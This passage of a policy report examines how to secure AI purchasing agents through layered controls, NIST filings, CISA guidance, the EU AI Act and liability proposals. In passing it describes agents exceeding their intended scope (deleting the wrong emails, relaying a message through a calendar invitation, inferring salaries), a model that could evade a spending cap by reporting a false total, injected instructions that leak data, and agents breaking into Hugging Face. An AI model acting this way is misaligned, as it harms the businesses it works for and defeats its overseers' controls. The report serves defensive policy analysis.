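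Layers can share a weakness even when no model is involved. With the poisoned invoice, the gateway and the wallet both checked the payee and the amount, so the second check could catch little that the first had missed. The company would gain more from checking a different fact, such as who asked for the payment, what it has already spent or whether anything arrived.

Each layer also adds delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking a task's scope and history could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, five such checks on each of 100 calls would add 50 seconds. Simple rules are much faster to apply, as Kodathala's gateway showed, so the company can use them for most calls and keep the slower checks for payments.

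Layers that fail for different reasons catch more attacks, but they also tend to block different legitimate orders, so false refusals add up. If five layers each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate orders, independently of one another, about 4.9% of those orders fail, or roughly one a month for a company that places 20 a month.

Studies often leave out how much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, and a defence can look secure because the agent gets little done. DRIFT, another defence that Xu and colleagues tested, let no attacks through on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack.

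Finally, the layers' rules can conflict. If the company raises its limit to $600 at the gateway but forgets to raise it on the card, a $550 order will reach the supplier and then fail at payment. Adding a fourth supplier could mean updating the gateway, the mandate and the accounting software.

Systems also combine rules differently. In AWS's Cedar, a rule that forbids an order overrides any rule that permits it, but *AESP* approves a payment if any one policy allows it. If an ordinary policy with a $500 limit and an emergency policy with a $1,000 limit both applied, *AESP* would allow payments up to $1,000. An administrator who copied the company's rules from one system to the other could therefore loosen a limit without changing any numbers.

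## Who do companies and governments say should do the enforcing?

Keeping limits consistent across the gateway, the card and the accounting software is easier once someone has decided which of them is responsible for which limit. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and many replies discussed who should do it. The Federal Register notice (2026) set a deadline of 9 March for replies and listed technical guidelines and ways of measuring security among the possible results.

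Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They found broad agreement that prompt injection is the biggest threat and that a model's own resistance to it isn't a sufficient control. Almost everyone wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of writing a new one. Respondents disagreed more about where the main control should be, and several favoured putting it in the part of the system they supply.

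### A job shared among layers

Anthropic (2026) told NIST that security is a property of the whole system and divided an agent into four layers. In the purchasing agent's case, most of them belong to the company that uses it:

| Anthropic's layer | What it can limit | Who controls it for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What the agent tries to do | The model provider |
| Tools | Which actions are available, and how far each one reaches | The company and its suppliers |
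| Harness (the runtime) | How calls run, and what the log records | The company |
| Environment | Files, network connections and credentials | The company, often through a cloud platform |

According to Anthropic, the harness and the environment determine how much harm follows when something goes wrong. A successful prompt injection does far less damage if the model is in a tight sandbox than if it has broad file access and stored passwords. Anthropic therefore thinks companies should focus less on whether an attacker can fool the model and more on what a fooled model could do. The same reasoning applies within a tool, since an agent that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay just anyone.

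The evidence supports this view, even though it suits Anthropic, which would be responsible for less if customers didn't rely on it to enforce limits. Some attacks still succeed against Anthropic's models, and when they do, a $500 cap in the customer's gateway still applies.

The filing also gives examples that a sandbox wouldn't stop. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes both groups. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In a third, an agent without access to the HR system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters. All three agents stay within their permissions. Anthropic points out that NIST's definition of a security incident, an event "without lawful authority", arguably leaves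 such cases out. To prevent them, either the model must use good judgement or someone must narrow the permissions beforehand.

Perplexity's filing, by Li and colleagues, proposes at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces. This layer could include a list of permitted tools, checks on the details of each call and a limit on how often the agent can make payments. Li and colleagues regard a model's ranking of its instructions as learned behavior, which training can strengthen but can't guarantee. They would also give agents roles, as companies do with staff, and cap the total risk an agent may take. The purchasing agent's monthly limit is a simple version of that cap, but money is much easier to add up than risk. Perplexity builds agents and could run the layer of code in its own software.

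Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that AI developers support, among the filers that want a fixed layer outside the model. But the forum itself recommended combining fixed controls with defences that reason about each situation, and it didn't specify which should prevail if they conflict. This matters because a reviewing model that can only add refusals leaves the $500 limit intact, while one that can overrule the gateway could let a $515 order through because it seems sensible.

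### Control through identity

The OpenID Foundation maintains sign-in standards that many websites use. In the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), one of its working groups argued that companies must control agents through identity and permissions as well as through the model. The group reasoned that even a model that resisted every prompt injection would be dangerous if it had excessive permissions or used credentials that nobody could audit.

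Its most important recommendation is to give each agent its own identity. Members reported that AI assistants at private equity firms had used partners' logins to read files about planned acquisitions, and that agents at insurers had decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs recorded the agent's actions as a person's. Members had also found tokens that lasted four months, but the group wants most tokens to expire within minutes.

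The OpenID Foundation also criticized model providers because most of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required static API keys in March for direct access to their models. Customers who wanted to keep those keys away from agents had to build a gateway. A model provider controls how customers sign in to its service, though it can't enforce the purchasing company's budget.

For dealings between companies, the group recommends a "trust fabric", a shared way to verify which agents, tools and credential issuers are genuine. Its example is OpenID Federation, the foundation's own standard. The group, whose members include security vendors, acknowledges that the standard doesn't address prompt injection or replace the checks at a gateway. A supplier could use it to confirm that the purchasing agent is genuine, but it wouldn't stop the supplier from selling that agent the $90 "handling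 kit".

### Who should decide at the website?

Anthropic accepts that website owners should decide how agents use their sites. It objects when infrastructure companies between agents and websites block agents by default or charge them for access. It argues that this gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, as a shop's ban on identified agents does.

Anthropic has a stake in this because its agents need to reach other companies' sites. Its point about incentives is still sound, but a small supplier may not have the staff to write its own rules for agents. Paying another company to apply a sensible default could also count as the owner's decision.

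Some lawmakers want to give websites less choice about admitting agents. A draft summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes an AI AGENT Act that would let agents reach a range of online platforms "openly and securely" and require the agents to be loyal to their users. This conflicts with the banks' refusal to let outside agents move money. Both could hold if a platform had to admit agents but could still limit what they do, as Walmart does with its spending caps.

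### Stronger duties for model providers

The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, would ask more of the companies that sell access to models. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, its filing, wants the major providers to commit to four things:

- flag activity that looks like a large deployment of autonomous agents
- refuse calls that are illegal or clearly against the user's interests
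- make customers who run autonomous agents disclose this and register
- set criteria for suspending accounts whose agents swarm, meaning that they act together in large numbers.

Mallah believes providers could do this with the monitoring they already have. That is plausible for swarms, because thousands of agents starting at once would stand out in a provider's traffic. It is much less plausible for a single bad purchase such as the handling kit. The provider would have to detect that a $90 item in an order from an approved supplier was against the customer's interests, which the model that proposed the order had failed to detect.

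He expects these duties to work alongside other controls. He wants fixed controls outside the model to come first, since they form a layer that "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". That is nearly right, but a model can still get past a gateway's cap by sending the gateway a false total.

Mallah also wants monitoring systems to be able to shut down agents in riskier deployments without waiting for a person. This would contain a fast-moving agent sooner, but it would also stop some harmless agents, because monitoring tools often misidentify them as intruders. He wants companies above a certain size or capability to report incidents, because they have reasons not to disclose them and no single company can recognise a pattern across all companies.

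Industry groups mostly oppose mandatory designs. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and let companies choose how to achieve them. Anthropic similarly warns that rules written now could lock in designs that turn out to be inferior. But a rule about outcomes works only if someone can measure them, and Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure agent security. For now, an inspector could much more easily check whether a company caps its agent's spending than whether the agent is secure.

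### Who gains from owning the control layer?

The filers' recommendations often match their business:

| Filer | What it recommends | What it sells or maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hard limits in the environment, alongside controls in other layers | Models and agents |
| Perplexity | Fixed code around the agent | Agents, including the Comet browser |
| OpenID Foundation | Separate identities, short-lived tokens and a trust fabric | Identity standards |
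| Okta | Treating agents as "first-class digital identities" | Identity software |
| GoDaddy | A naming service for agents, tied to web domains | Web domains |
| Future of Life Institute | Controls outside the model, and more duties for model providers | No product, but it campaigns for stricter rules |

A match like this is a reason to check an argument, but the argument may still be right. Okta, for example, is adding AI agent platforms to its catalogue of more than 8,200 integrations, so it would gain customers if NIST told companies to register their agents. But the purchasing company does need to distinguish its agent from its office manager, regardless of who sells the software. Okta's case would be weaker if it claimed that registration was enough, because an identity provider has no record of what the agent has spent or whether the paper arrived.

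Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about what happens once NIST chooses a design. Every other company would have to build for it, and the firm that proposed it would have a lasting advantage. They don't think one firm could easily dictate the result now, because the filers work at so many different layers. Only ACT, a trade group for app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

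This problem would remain even if the standard were voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to start requiring it.

### What official guidance asks, and of whom

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). It therefore doesn't leave enforcement to any one of these groups.

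The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by TinyFish, a technology vendor. Under this advice, the purchasing company would favour suppliers that accept returns, and would pay by card rather than by a transfer it can't get back. Mallah says it is easier to reduce the number of irreversible actions than to reverse them, because by the time anyone tries to undo an agent's mistake, the message has gone out or the payment has settled.

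This guidance isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary and focuses on the organisation that deploys the agent. Under the framework, that organisation should restrict the agent's tools and access in advance, make specific people accountable, and decide which actions need human approval.

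The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in the US Congress, would also focus on organisations whose networks agents use. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that the bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and build in logging and security. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's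 duties.

In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to businesses that build on those models.

An agent that buys paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules wouldn't oblige anyone to enforce its $500 limit. They would require much more of the same company if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

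### How liability could move enforcement

A company has more reason to build a check if it would otherwise pay for the harm. In an early case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

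The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, without buying or changing anything. But the decision put the cost on the company that knew the correct policy and could have fixed the mistake. A supplier could make a similar argument if the purchasing company refused to pay for the $450 games console. The purchasing company chose the agent and set its limits, and the supplier couldn't have known that the company wanted only office supplies.

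The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable as well. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

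Hawley predicts that AI companies facing this risk would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill would give OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, another reason to isolate its test systems. But it would do little to enforce ordinary permissions, because an agent that spends too much at a supplier's shop using the company's own token hasn't hacked anything.

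Contracts can move the cost in the other direction. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Some banks' terms place similar responsibility on customers who use agents. A company that accepts such terms has a strong reason to install a gateway, but its AI provider has less reason to make the model safer.

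Two proposals would restrict these terms. Under the AI LEAD Act, courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contract terms between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. It would also treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

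The model bill would allow courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The injured party could usually recover the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the purchasing agent email a supplier's confidential price list to a competitor. The provider might pay part of the supplier's loss because its model followed the instruction, and the company might pay the rest because it let the agent email any address. Both would have a reason to improve their controls, but a court would first have to establish what caused the leak, and ordinary logs often don't show that.

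Existing law may already provide some enforcement. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told an October discussion that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. If courts come to judge precautions by a NIST standard, a company that gave its agent the finance director's login could find that hard to defend. Criminal cases are more difficult because prosecutors generally have to prove a state of mind such as intent or recklessness, and an agent can break the law without anyone having meant it to.

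Better records of consent would settle some disputes. The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the Senate as S. 5051, would have NIST identify or develop standards for giving an agent limited, verifiable permission and for withdrawing it. In its analysis of the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expects questions about who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, is manipulated by a prompt injection or follows an ambiguous instruction. For example, a user might ask for "a good hotel in New York" and get a much more expensive room than expected. Similarly, if the office manager asked for good paper and the agent bought a luxury brand for $490, the record would show that she had authorised the purchase, but not whether she wanted paper that expensive.
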